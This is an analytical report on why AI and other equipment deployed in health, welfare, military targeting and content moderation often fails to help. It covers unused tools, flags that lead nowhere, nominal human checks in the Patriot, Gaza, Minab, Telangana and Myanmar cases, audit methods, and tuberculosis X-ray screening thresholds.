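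One response is to buy equipment that needs less skill. Madzimbamuto, in *Ventilators are not the answer in Africa*, argues that most COVID-19 patients need oxygen and supportive care, and that African hospitals need equipment simpler to use than a ventilator. This is a good argument where the main constraint is a shortage of trained operators, but simpler equipment can stand idle too. In another state audit, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that oxygen concentrators were still in their packaging and that 57% of the state's donated and centrally funded oxygen plants were not commissioned or not working in December 2023.

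### AI tools that staff do not open

Comparable figures for AI are scarce. Unused software is harder for an auditor to spot than an incubator still in its carton. Usage logs would reveal it, but vendors have little reason to publish them. The best figures therefore come from tools that staff did use, so they probably give too favourable a picture.

Penda Health's early software is one of the few cases where the loss of beneficial advice can be estimated at two successive steps. In the safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, officers asked for advice in 47% of consultations and acted on 22% of the beneficial advice. If the remaining consultations would have produced beneficial advice at the same rate, officers acted on only about 10% of the beneficial advice the software could have given.

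That estimate is rough, and the 90% loss is not all waste. Officers may have skipped the software in simple cases, where there was less useful advice to lose, and may have had good reasons for ignoring some of the advice. Even so, a company report that officers used the tool in nearly half of consultations would have given a much better impression than the 10% figure.

Penda later made the software run automatically, so officers no longer had to ask for its advice. This required no extra staff or training. In the randomised trial, officers then at least partly followed 78% of the sound advice in red alerts. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 22% because it covers only red alerts. But automatic advice reaches officers who would not have thought to ask for it, and they are probably the most likely to miss something.

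AI that depends on another machine also depends on that machine's operators. Software that reads X-rays could interpret an image in place of an absent radiologist, but it could not replace the technician who takes the image. At the health centre in Bihar with two idle X-ray machines, even perfect software would have had no images to read. A planner should work out the chain of steps for the X-ray machine first, because the AI cannot help more patients than the machine can serve.

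### Correct flags that lead nowhere

An AI can be in use and give correct results but still do no good because nobody acts on them. In the Kenyan trial, staff tested only 5% to 6% of the patients classed as at risk of diabetes, with or without the software.

Greater accuracy does little to make up for a loss of that size. Suppose that 1,000 people in a district have undiagnosed diabetes, that software flags 80% of them and that clinics test 5% of those it flags. Forty of them would then get a test. If a better model flagged 95%, the number would rise to about 48. If the clinics kept the old model and tested 10%, it would rise to 80. The clinics would also have to test some people without diabetes whom the software had flagged by mistake, which would add to the cost of the second option, but it may still be the better use of the money.

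The person who receives a flag is often not to blame when no care follows. A clinical officer may agree with the software and order a blood count, but the hospital's counter may have no reagent, as happened at several hospitals in Bihar. The software's log would still record that she accepted the advice, so the acceptance rate can be high even when patients do not get the tests they need. A clinic can find these failures only by comparing the flags with laboratory and treatment records.

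Such a flag may also do some harm. It takes up the officer's time and may worry the patient. If she keeps seeing recommendations she cannot follow, she may reasonably start to ignore them all, including the few she could have acted on.

### Whether AI has a shorter chain

The comparison with drones and ventilators may be too pessimistic for software that gives written advice. ScanEagle equipment had to be moved through a war zone and could take more than three weeks to get from the warehouse to a site, a delay that software would avoid. The software also needs no separate operator, because the clinical officer would be seeing the patient anyway. The physicians in the Pakistani trials took a 20-hour course on language models, so a clinic that lost a trained user could train a replacement in a week or two rather than a year.

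If software avoided all the losses before the point where somebody has to understand the output, only two steps would remain. If 90% of purchases survived each step, 81% would do some good, compared with 53% for the full chain. If 70% survived each step, 49% would do some good, compared with 12%. A shorter chain therefore helps most where each step is least reliable, which is also where there are the fewest specialists.

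This best case leaves out several things that Penda already had. Its clinics kept electronic records, which the software needs and a clinic that works on paper would first have to set up. Penda also had people to repair the software and coach officers in using it. A public clinic that received only the software might lose much more at the early steps.

The 20-hour course also understates the training needed to check a model's outputs, because the people who took it were already physicians. It taught them to use a language model, but they had spent years acquiring the knowledge they needed to judge its advice. The ScanEagle crews had a similar gap between flying the aircraft and analysing the video.

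A shortage of trained people may be harder to notice with AI than with a ventilator. A ventilator without an operator stays in the storeroom, where an auditor or a patient's family can see that it is unused. An AI adviser is easy to operate, so a clinic can use it for every patient even if nobody there can tell when it is wrong. Its usage figures would then be high despite the shortage.

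## Systems used without a real check in war, welfare and content moderation

An AI system in daily use can have a named person responsible for approving every output and still have no working check, if that person would approve a wrong output just as readily as a correct one. This produces the same paperwork as a real check. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to know how many outputs there were, how many people checked them, what those people could verify and what happened to the errors. Some of the most detailed information comes from armed forces, which occasionally publish investigations of their own mistakes.

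### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. It follows programmed rules, so few people would now call it AI, but its crews had much the same job as anyone who supervises an AI. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's research on what went wrong with the system in Iraq, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises it (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

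During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the system a substantial success against enemy missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,500 for each of those missiles.

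Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%. However, the batteries fired at only eleven targets, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew needed the second figure when a threat appeared on the screen. Where real threats are rare, a system can classify almost everything correctly and still raise alarms that are often false.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power that the aircrew could not see.

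That silence gave the Patriot crew little reason to be more confident, because the software had already used the lack of a reply to classify the aircraft as a missile, so their check repeated one of its tests. They had little other information. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They also had not received the codes for a second identification signal.

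The British investigators found that the crew were fully trained, but their training covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq and did little to prepare them for false alarms. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

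Commanders then tried to add a check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley says that the officer only meant to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself, and the interceptor hit the F-18, which was where the false missile should have been. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight. The officer had the authority to prevent the shot, but either did not know or did not remember that ordering the launchers to ready would cause it.

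The Patriot force had operators, unlike the ScanEagle programme, but they lacked practice in judging what the software reported. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that twelve years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had let officers' other skills decline, including some they needed to keep track of friendly aircraft. Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army shortened training and used less experienced crews because it had come to believe the system was reliable. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

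*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys systems and develops their software. Much of Hawley's account fits this view. He complains that the Pentagon tests most systems with users only when it is too late to change the design. A crew could hardly compensate for classification rules so broad that a descending Tornado jet met them.

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This kept the crews from making the same mistake, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley says it effectively removed the system from combat. No more missiles came, so the coalition never learned what harm the restriction might have done. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less optimistic, because people are poor at watching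 a system for hours and then taking over within a minute. By 2017 the Army had added false alarms to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it had not lengthened the training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

### Targets in Gaza

A Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a missile might have been about to hit them. Reports from Gaza describe even shorter checks, though there the army set the pace. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes software, called Lavender, that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The officers said that at its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people as possible targets, most of them suspected junior militants.

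One officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This could catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman, not if it had marked the wrong man, for example because a militant had given his phone to his brother. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from his stamp of approval.

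The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Only then did the army let officers adopt the software's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A sample audit is a sound way to estimate an error rate, but it can't correct errors outside the sample. If one in ten of 37,000 people was marked wrongly, that is 3,700 people, most of whom the audit would not have identified.

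The 90% figure may also have been too high for much of the list. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers lowered the score at which Lavender marked somebody. A lower threshold usually brings in more doubtful cases, so the army would have needed a new sample each time. The system's definition of a militant was also loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

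The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and that staff assess expected harm to civilians for each strike.

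Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks whether anyone properly analysed the targets between the software's initial output and the strike. The military's statement describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. A commander could accept a 20-second examination even where a directive requires an independent one. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software identified militants at all. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems. The officers are anonymous, and it is not known how typical B.'s 20 seconds were.

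If his account is right, the short checks came largely from a decision about priorities. One of the officers defended them by saying that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes another source, who had told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That claim is doubtful unless the army also insisted on its pace. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 people in about 206 hours. If a serious examination took an hour, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish the list in about 46 days. The older procedure, in which officers cross-checked the evidence on each person, may well have taken longer than an hour, but the army could have accepted fewer or later strikes.

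B. said that commanders shouted at his unit to produce more targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli aircraft hit more than 3,500 sites in the first two weeks of December 2023, or roughly 250 a day. It also reports that the military credited another AI system, the Gospel, with helping to select many of its targets. Under that pressure, extra analysts might have approved more targets at 20 seconds each instead of checking each one for longer.

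Grief and anger can distort judgement, and B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a reason to have a calmer person check the evidence, but it does not make an error rate of 10% acceptable when two of the officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so an analyst would have needed other evidence to compare them with, as well as more time.

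### The school in Minab

More people helped check the target in Minab, a town in southern Iran, but the mistake still got through. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school there. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. It draws on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon has not released the investigation, so their account could be incomplete or self-serving.

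American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence and helps planners choose and rank targets. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for striking them.

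The error predated the software's involvement. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the American target database still listed it as military. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a note about them went into a tool with no link to that database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries.

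The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders among those who reviewed the target. All of them appear to have been confident that the site was military. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a wrong record, only about 3% of wrong records would get past all of them. But if all five relied on the same record and it contained no sign of the error, every wrong record would get through, because even a lawyer who applied the law correctly to the recorded facts could approve a strike on a school.

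According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are accurate, each side left the checking of the intelligence to the other. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the feature, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, says it has already found some anomalies. That is promising, but it doesn't show how many errors the feature misses.

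Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the compound was probably on a target list analysts had built over decades, and that people would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Their account is a good reason not to describe Minab as a case of AI choosing a school. However, a search can prevent a strike only if somebody runs it and has time to act on the result.

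The investigation's officials blame the shortage of time. Zee News reports that preparing target lists used to take staff hours but took minutes with Maven's help. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, had made a similar comparison as a selling point. In remarks carried by Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in Iran one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. On a 40-hour week, that is at least 50 hours of work per target in 2003 and 2.4 minutes in 2026. These are a vendor's round numbers and cover planning as a whole, but 2.4 minutes is too short for anyone to examine a site's recent history.

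Central Command had also cut the team responsible for looking for civilians from ten people to one, and no member of the team reviewed the Minab site. At an hour per target, ten people would have needed 100 hours each to cover 1,000 targets, and one person would have needed about half a year. Even the full team could not have examined every target in the few days available, but it could have started with buildings near homes and streets.

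Months later, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a human had verified the target. They had received no official explanation as of a Military Times report later that month. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

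### Too few people, or too little time allowed

These cases call for different remedies. The Patriot crews needed better training, a working radio link and rules suited to Iraq. Hiring more operators with the same training would have changed little. In Gaza, if the officers are right, the remedy is an order from superiors forbidding any strike until an analyst has examined the evidence, even if this means fewer strikes. Central Command had too few people to look for civilians only because somebody had cut the team. Restoring the nine posts would help only if commanders waited for the team's answer before they fired.

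One way to tell a shortage of reviewers from a decision not to check properly is to look at what managers did when outputs exceeded review capacity. If they held cases back until somebody could examine them, they treated the check as necessary and were short of people. If they kept output constant and shortened the check, more staff may only increase the number of approvals. Both causes can be present, since an organisation that puts little value on a check will seldom pay for people to do it.

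### Ration cards in Telangana

Governments make the same choice with less violent consequences. The Indian state of Telangana has used a system called Samagra Vedika to judge who is entitled to subsidised food. It tries to match records from different departments that belong to the same person. A household that appears to own a car, for example, can then lose its food card.

*How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (Al Jazeera, 2024) reported that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications. The algorithm came into use partway through that period, so it cannot account for all of these decisions. One family lost its food because the algorithm had confused the husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner with a similar name.

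Officials were supposed to verify exclusions in the field. They could easily have caught this mistake by visiting the house and asking about the car, without understanding the matching software. But families lost their cards without notice and then had to prove they were eligible. Al Jazeera found that even when families brought evidence, officials often preferred the software's result.

In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to re-verify the cancelled cards in the field. The state received 491,899 requests and, according to Al Jazeera, found 15,471 families eligible among the first 205,734 it processed, or 7.5%. The true share of wrongful cancellations could be lower, because people who knew they were ineligible had little reason to apply. It could also be higher, because some families must have moved away, given up or never heard about the review, and the officials processing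 the requests may have relied on the same faulty records.

The state had maintained that the cancelled cards belonged to people who did not deserve them and that removing them saved public money. That was probably true of many cards, and a government has good reason to remove duplicates, but it does not explain why officials did not visit the households. At an hour per household, including travel, visiting 1.86 million households would take about 1,060 officials working for one year, or around 210 working for five. Telangana has some 35 million people and could have found that many, particularly since the visits required little expertise. The state could also have kept each card valid until the visit, so that a shortage of officials would have delayed its savings instead of a family's food.

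### Facebook in Myanmar

Content moderation requires reviewers who can read the language. Facebook's software selected the posts shown to people in Myanmar long before the company had many such reviewers. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Reuters, 2018) reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing problem posts for the company could speak Burmese. By June 2018 there were about 60, or one for every 300,000 of the country's 18 million users. By then, the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country, and United Nations investigators had criticised Facebook's role in spreading hatred against them.

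Facebook reviewers who could not read Burmese could check little. Reuters found that the company's automatic translation had turned a call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow. A reviewer who relied on the translation could have followed every rule and still left the post up. Facebook also depended heavily on users to report posts, so hateful material in a group whose members all approved of it could go unreported.

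Facebook admitted in August 2018 that it had been too slow to act, and promised at least 100 Burmese-language reviewers by the end of the year. It also said that its software found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. This was progress, but the figure covers only posts the company removed. If there were 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removed 100, including 52 that its software found before users reported them, it could report 52% while 900 stayed up. To estimate how much of all the hate speech the software found, Burmese speakers would have to read a random sample of all posts.

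Burmese has tens of millions of speakers, so Facebook's shortage of reviewers came more from its hiring decisions than from a lack of people who knew the language. The company needed time to recruit and train reviewers, but it could have started sooner or limited how widely its software spread posts in the meantime.

In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled, over the objection of Facebook's parent company, Meta, that it had jurisdiction to hear a case from Ethiopians who accuse Meta of promoting posts that incited killings during the war in Tigray. In January 2025 Meta had announced that it would rely less on automated removal and generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations. This should reduce wrongful removals, which are a problem where software handles a language badly. But it also makes moderation depend more on user reports and on having enough people who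 can read them, which Facebook lacked in Myanmar.

### How an auditor can recognise a nominal check

An auditor can often spot a nominal check in the system's log, although each of the usual signs can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign in the log | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers approve nearly 100% of outputs | The AI is rarely wrong | Have experts re-examine a random sample of approvals |
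| Each approval takes seconds | The case is simple, or the checker already knows it | Time how long it takes to open and read the evidence |
| The log contains no reversals | No errors occurred, or staff correct them elsewhere | Trace complaints and known errors back to the original approval |

The checker in the earlier example catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, she would reject about 49 outputs in 1,000. A log with 1,000 approvals and no rejections would be very hard to explain if she were really checking. Even if the AI were wrong only 1% of the time and she never rejected a correct output, she would reject about 6 in 1,000, and the chance of seeing no rejections would be about 1 in 400. With only 100 outputs, that chance rises to 55%, so a small clinic's log may be too short to show whether anyone really checked the outputs.

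Average times can mislead because a checker who spends ten minutes on one case and five seconds on each of the next nine still averages over a minute per case. The auditor should therefore look at the whole range of times, especially at the busiest hours. The log should also record whether the checker opened the evidence. In Gaza, a log of 20-second approvals would have been a strong warning by itself, but in Telangana the auditor would have had to ask how many officials had visited a house.

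An auditor can test a checker more directly by slipping outputs with known errors into her queue. If she approves all 20 wrong outputs, her detection rate is very probably below 14%. The auditor must withdraw the test cases before anyone acts on them, and armed forces would have to run such tests in exercises.

Once managers know which signs an auditor looks for, they can produce better figures without better checks. If a ministry requires checkers to reject at least 2% of outputs, an overloaded checker can reject a few at random, which adds new errors and catches hardly any existing ones. A checker can meet a minimum time per case just as easily by leaving the case open on screen. Expert review of a sample of both approvals and rejections is harder to fake, though it requires some of the same scarce people.

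The log in Minab might have passed an audit of approval rates and times. Several qualified people reviewed the target, and they may have rejected other targets that day. An auditor could have found the weakness by asking each reviewer what evidence they had used from outside the target database.

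## Letting AI decide without a human reader for each case

An organisation that lacks the staff to properly check an AI's outputs can focus on testing the AI beforehand, then let it do a narrow task without anyone reviewing each case. The best-developed example is screening for tuberculosis (TB), a curable bacterial infection, usually of the lungs. Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, report that TB killed about 1.23 million people in 2024, and that about 2.4 million of the 10.7 million who fell ill went undiagnosed or unreported. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease before a person feels ill, but many of the countries with the most TB have too few people who can read one.

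### How software reads a chest X-ray

A radiographer takes a digital X-ray, and computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches it for patterns learned from earlier images. The software scores the image, from 0 to 100 in some products and from 0 to 1 in others. It also produces a second image showing the suspicious areas, according to the Malaysian Ministry of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*.

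The screening programme chooses a threshold score. Anyone who scores above it gives a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for DNA from the TB bacterium. Anyone who scores below it and has no symptoms usually goes home. A lower threshold misses fewer people with TB but sends more healthy people for testing.

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Uganda, only 23.7% of people who scored 0.9 or more and were tested had a positive laboratory result. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance of TB. To set its threshold, a programme also needs laboratory results from people like those it plans to screen.

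### What WHO recommends

In 2021 WHO made a conditional recommendation that programmes "may" use CAD in place of human readers for people aged 15 and older, in populations where it recommends TB screening. The recommendation also covers triage, in which staff sort patients who have come to a clinic. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives two main reasons for letting software replace human readers of X-rays for TB. Many places have no trained readers, and trained readers often disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. WHO's expert panel looked at three independent evaluations of three products, without knowing the brand names. The evaluators had set each product to catch 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB. The results for software and human readers overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference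 between them. The panel added that in many clinics general practitioners without radiology training read the X-rays, so the software may compare even better with the readers patients have there. This is plausible, although the evaluations compared the software with more skilled readers.

The panel had no data on whether the software could detect other lung diseases. If nobody reads the images that score low for TB, a person with early lung cancer could go home undiagnosed even though the tumour is visible on the X-ray. Some newer products screen for several conditions, which reduces this risk if they detect them accurately.

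The recommendation still stands, and WHO (2025) repeated it in guidelines on TB and other illnesses. Six products met WHO's standards after an independent evaluation, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a WHO announcement republished by the patient organisation EATG. WHO does not yet recommend CAD for children under 15, though Pillay wrongly states the reverse. People who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before they start treatment.

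WHO's approval process leaves some work to people. A draft specification from WHO (2024) covers only software that replaces the human reader. Trained radiographers still have to take a usable image and notice anything that could mislead the software, such as an implant. The specification leaves health ministries and programme managers to find out whether a product improves care. In the terms used earlier, humans are in command of the programme but not in the loop for each reading.

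### An invented screening programme

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have TB. Sensitivity is the share of people with TB whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without TB whom it clears. The programme can choose between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold: 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity | Higher threshold: 80% sensitivity, 85% specificity |
|---|---|---|
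| People with TB flagged | 90 | 80 |
| People without TB flagged | 2,970 | 1,485 |
| Laboratory tests needed | 3,060 | 1,565 |
| People with TB missed | 10 | 20 |

The lower threshold finds ten more people with TB and uses 1,495 more tests, or about 150 for each extra person found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the laboratory could do with the tests.

The laboratory now does the checking instead of the reader, and it can also run short of capacity. If the programme screens 200 people a day, the lower threshold sends the laboratory about 61 samples a day and the higher one about 31. A laboratory that can process 60 a day would fall steadily further behind at the lower threshold. Patients would then wait longer for their results, and some would move or lose interest before getting them.

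WHO now recommends pooling samples, which can stretch a laboratory's capacity, according to *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB*. The laboratory mixes several samples, tests the mixture and retests the samples individually only if the mixture is positive. At the lower threshold, about 3% of the 3,060 samples would contain TB. Pools of four would take 765 first tests, and about 86 pools would need four more tests each, for a total of about 1,110 tests instead of 3,060. This assumes that every person flagged gives a sample and that mixing never hides a weak positive, so the real reduction in tests would be smaller or would come with a few more missed cases.

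### South Africa

Real communities can be harder to screen than the invented one. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, tested the product CAD4TB on X-rays from five South African community studies. They compared its scores with laboratory results for 501 people with TB and 938 without. When they set it to catch 90% of the people with TB, it correctly cleared only 44.9% of the others. WHO's target is for a screening test to catch more than 90% of people with TB and correctly clear more than 70% of those without it.

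Software that misses the target can still do better than human readers. Expert readers who looked for signs of active TB caught 70.7% of cases and correctly cleared 63.5% of the people without TB. At a threshold of 24, the software caught 76.2% and cleared 70.6%, so a rule that returned the work to the readers because the software had missed the target would have made screening worse.

Scott and colleagues also modelled what would happen to 10,000 people if 1% had TB. Their costs include both testing and treatment.

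| Who gets a laboratory test | Tests | People with TB found | People wrongly diagnosed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 198 | $305,338 |
| People at the threshold of 5 | 5,545 | 59 | 109 | $220,036 |
| People at the threshold of 24 | 2,987 | 50 | 58 | $145,636 |
| People at the threshold of 50 | 1,082 | 40 | 20 | $89,086 |

The laboratory test is also imperfect, and would find only 65 of the 100 people with TB even if everyone had it. At the threshold of 5, most people with a positive laboratory result (109 of 168) would not have TB, because healthy people greatly outnumber the sick. A confirmatory test makes it much safer to do without a human reader, but a clinician may still need to judge whether a person with no symptoms and a weakly positive result should start months of treatment.

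In the model, each further case also costs more to find. Scott and colleagues report an average of $2,207 per case at the threshold of 50 and $3,745 at the threshold of 5. But lowering the threshold from 24 to 5 costs about $8,300 for each extra person found, and going from 5 to testing everyone costs about $14,200. A ministry that looked only at the averages would underestimate the cost of finding the last few cases. However, the model leaves out the people whom a missed patient goes on to infect.

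The software was less accurate for some of the patients who most needed it. Among HIV-negative people, it scored a random person with TB higher than a random person without TB 85% of the time, compared with 76% among people with HIV. It also did worse in people over 55 and in those who had had TB before. If it has enough laboratory tests, a programme could use a lower threshold for these groups or send people with HIV straight for testing.

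### Uganda and the cases nobody tests

The South African figures probably understate the software's specificity in a whole community. Most of the people without TB in that study had symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray, so they were harder to clear than the average person. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues used another product, qXR, to screen 52,835 people around Kampala, whether or not they had symptoms. They estimated that, at a threshold of 0.1, it caught 89.9% of people with TB and correctly cleared 83.6% of those without. At those rates, screening 10,000 people of whom 1% have TB would lead to about 1,700 laboratory tests, compared with more than 5,500 using the South African figures at nearly the same sensitivity.

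But the sensitivity estimate depends on an assumption about the people who scored below 0.1, about 83% of those screened, because staff did not ask them for sputum. Based on another Ugandan study, Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of these people would have tested positive. If the true share was 0.3%, the software caught only 74.5% of people with TB at the same threshold.

Testing a random sample of low scorers could settle this, but the sample would have to be large. Among 1,000 of them, a programme would expect to find one case if the rate is 0.1% and three if it is 0.3%, which is too small a difference to tell the two rates apart reliably. Among 10,000, it would expect 10 or 30. Few screening programmes could afford that many tests, though a country might manage it once as part of a national TB survey.

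Radiologists and software would both miss some people with TB even if they read every X-ray perfectly, because some of those people's X-rays show no sign of the disease. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* found that, across 17 national surveys, an average of 83% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB had an abnormal X-ray.

Sung and colleagues also tried separate thresholds by age and sex. A man under 40 with a score of 0.47 had about the same 2% chance of a positive test as a woman of 40 or older with a score of 0.89. With specificity held constant, the separate thresholds raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9%, or about two more people found for every 100 with TB. They cost almost nothing once the programme has set them up, but staff would have to explain why a woman went home while her son, who had a lower score, gave a sample.

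### A screening truck in Manila

A TB screening project in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila, shows how a programme chooses a threshold in practice. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières screened 14,739 people there with an X-ray truck and CAD4TB, and found 633 cases (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*).

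Before the software arrived, radiologists on site had sent 35% of people for a laboratory test. The team ran 641 of the earlier X-rays through the software and chose a threshold score of 25, which would refer slightly more people than the radiologists had. The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people the software referred, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer no more than about 35%. In the first two weeks it referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32.

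The laboratory's capacity therefore limited how low the threshold could be set. The project also bought two more testing machines and hired a technician for each. It needed less of the radiologists' time but more of the laboratory technicians' time, and they were also scarce. A city official told the researchers that four technicians in the district served ten health centres.

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have avoided 402 of the tests the team had done but missed 7 of 340 cases, or one case for every 57 tests avoided. Staff resisted reducing sensitivity at first but accepted it after seeing how few people in that range tested positive. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%, though Scott and colleagues give the manufacturer's threshold for the same version as 50. In South Africa, catching 90% of cases with the software required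 a threshold of 5. Local results appear to be a better basis for setting the threshold than the manufacturer's default.

Carnimeo and colleagues conclude that the higher threshold left few cases undetected, but the 340 cases include only people who scored at least 28. The project tested people with lower scores only if they had symptoms. In South Africa, a threshold of 24 missed about a quarter of people with TB. If the software performed similarly in Tondo, it missed far more people with TB than the comparison of thresholds suggests, although the symptom questions would have caught some of them.

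Phillips and colleagues report that radiologists read every X-ray before the software arrived and afterwards read only those above the threshold. Since the software referred about 28% of people, this cut the radiologists' reading by roughly 72%. Flagged people received two checks, from a radiologist and a laboratory, while people who scored low and had no symptoms received none. Reading the flagged X-rays can reveal other diseases or TB that the laboratory test missed. But if the purpose is to find the software's mistakes, a radiologist might do more good by spending part of that time checking a sample of the cleared X-rays.

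Staff knew about the gap, and one rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100 because it had cleared some X-rays on which they could see something wrong. Another wanted to be able to order tests for people below the threshold but conceded that this would use up resources. Residents had mixed views on how reliable such a "high-tech" tool was.

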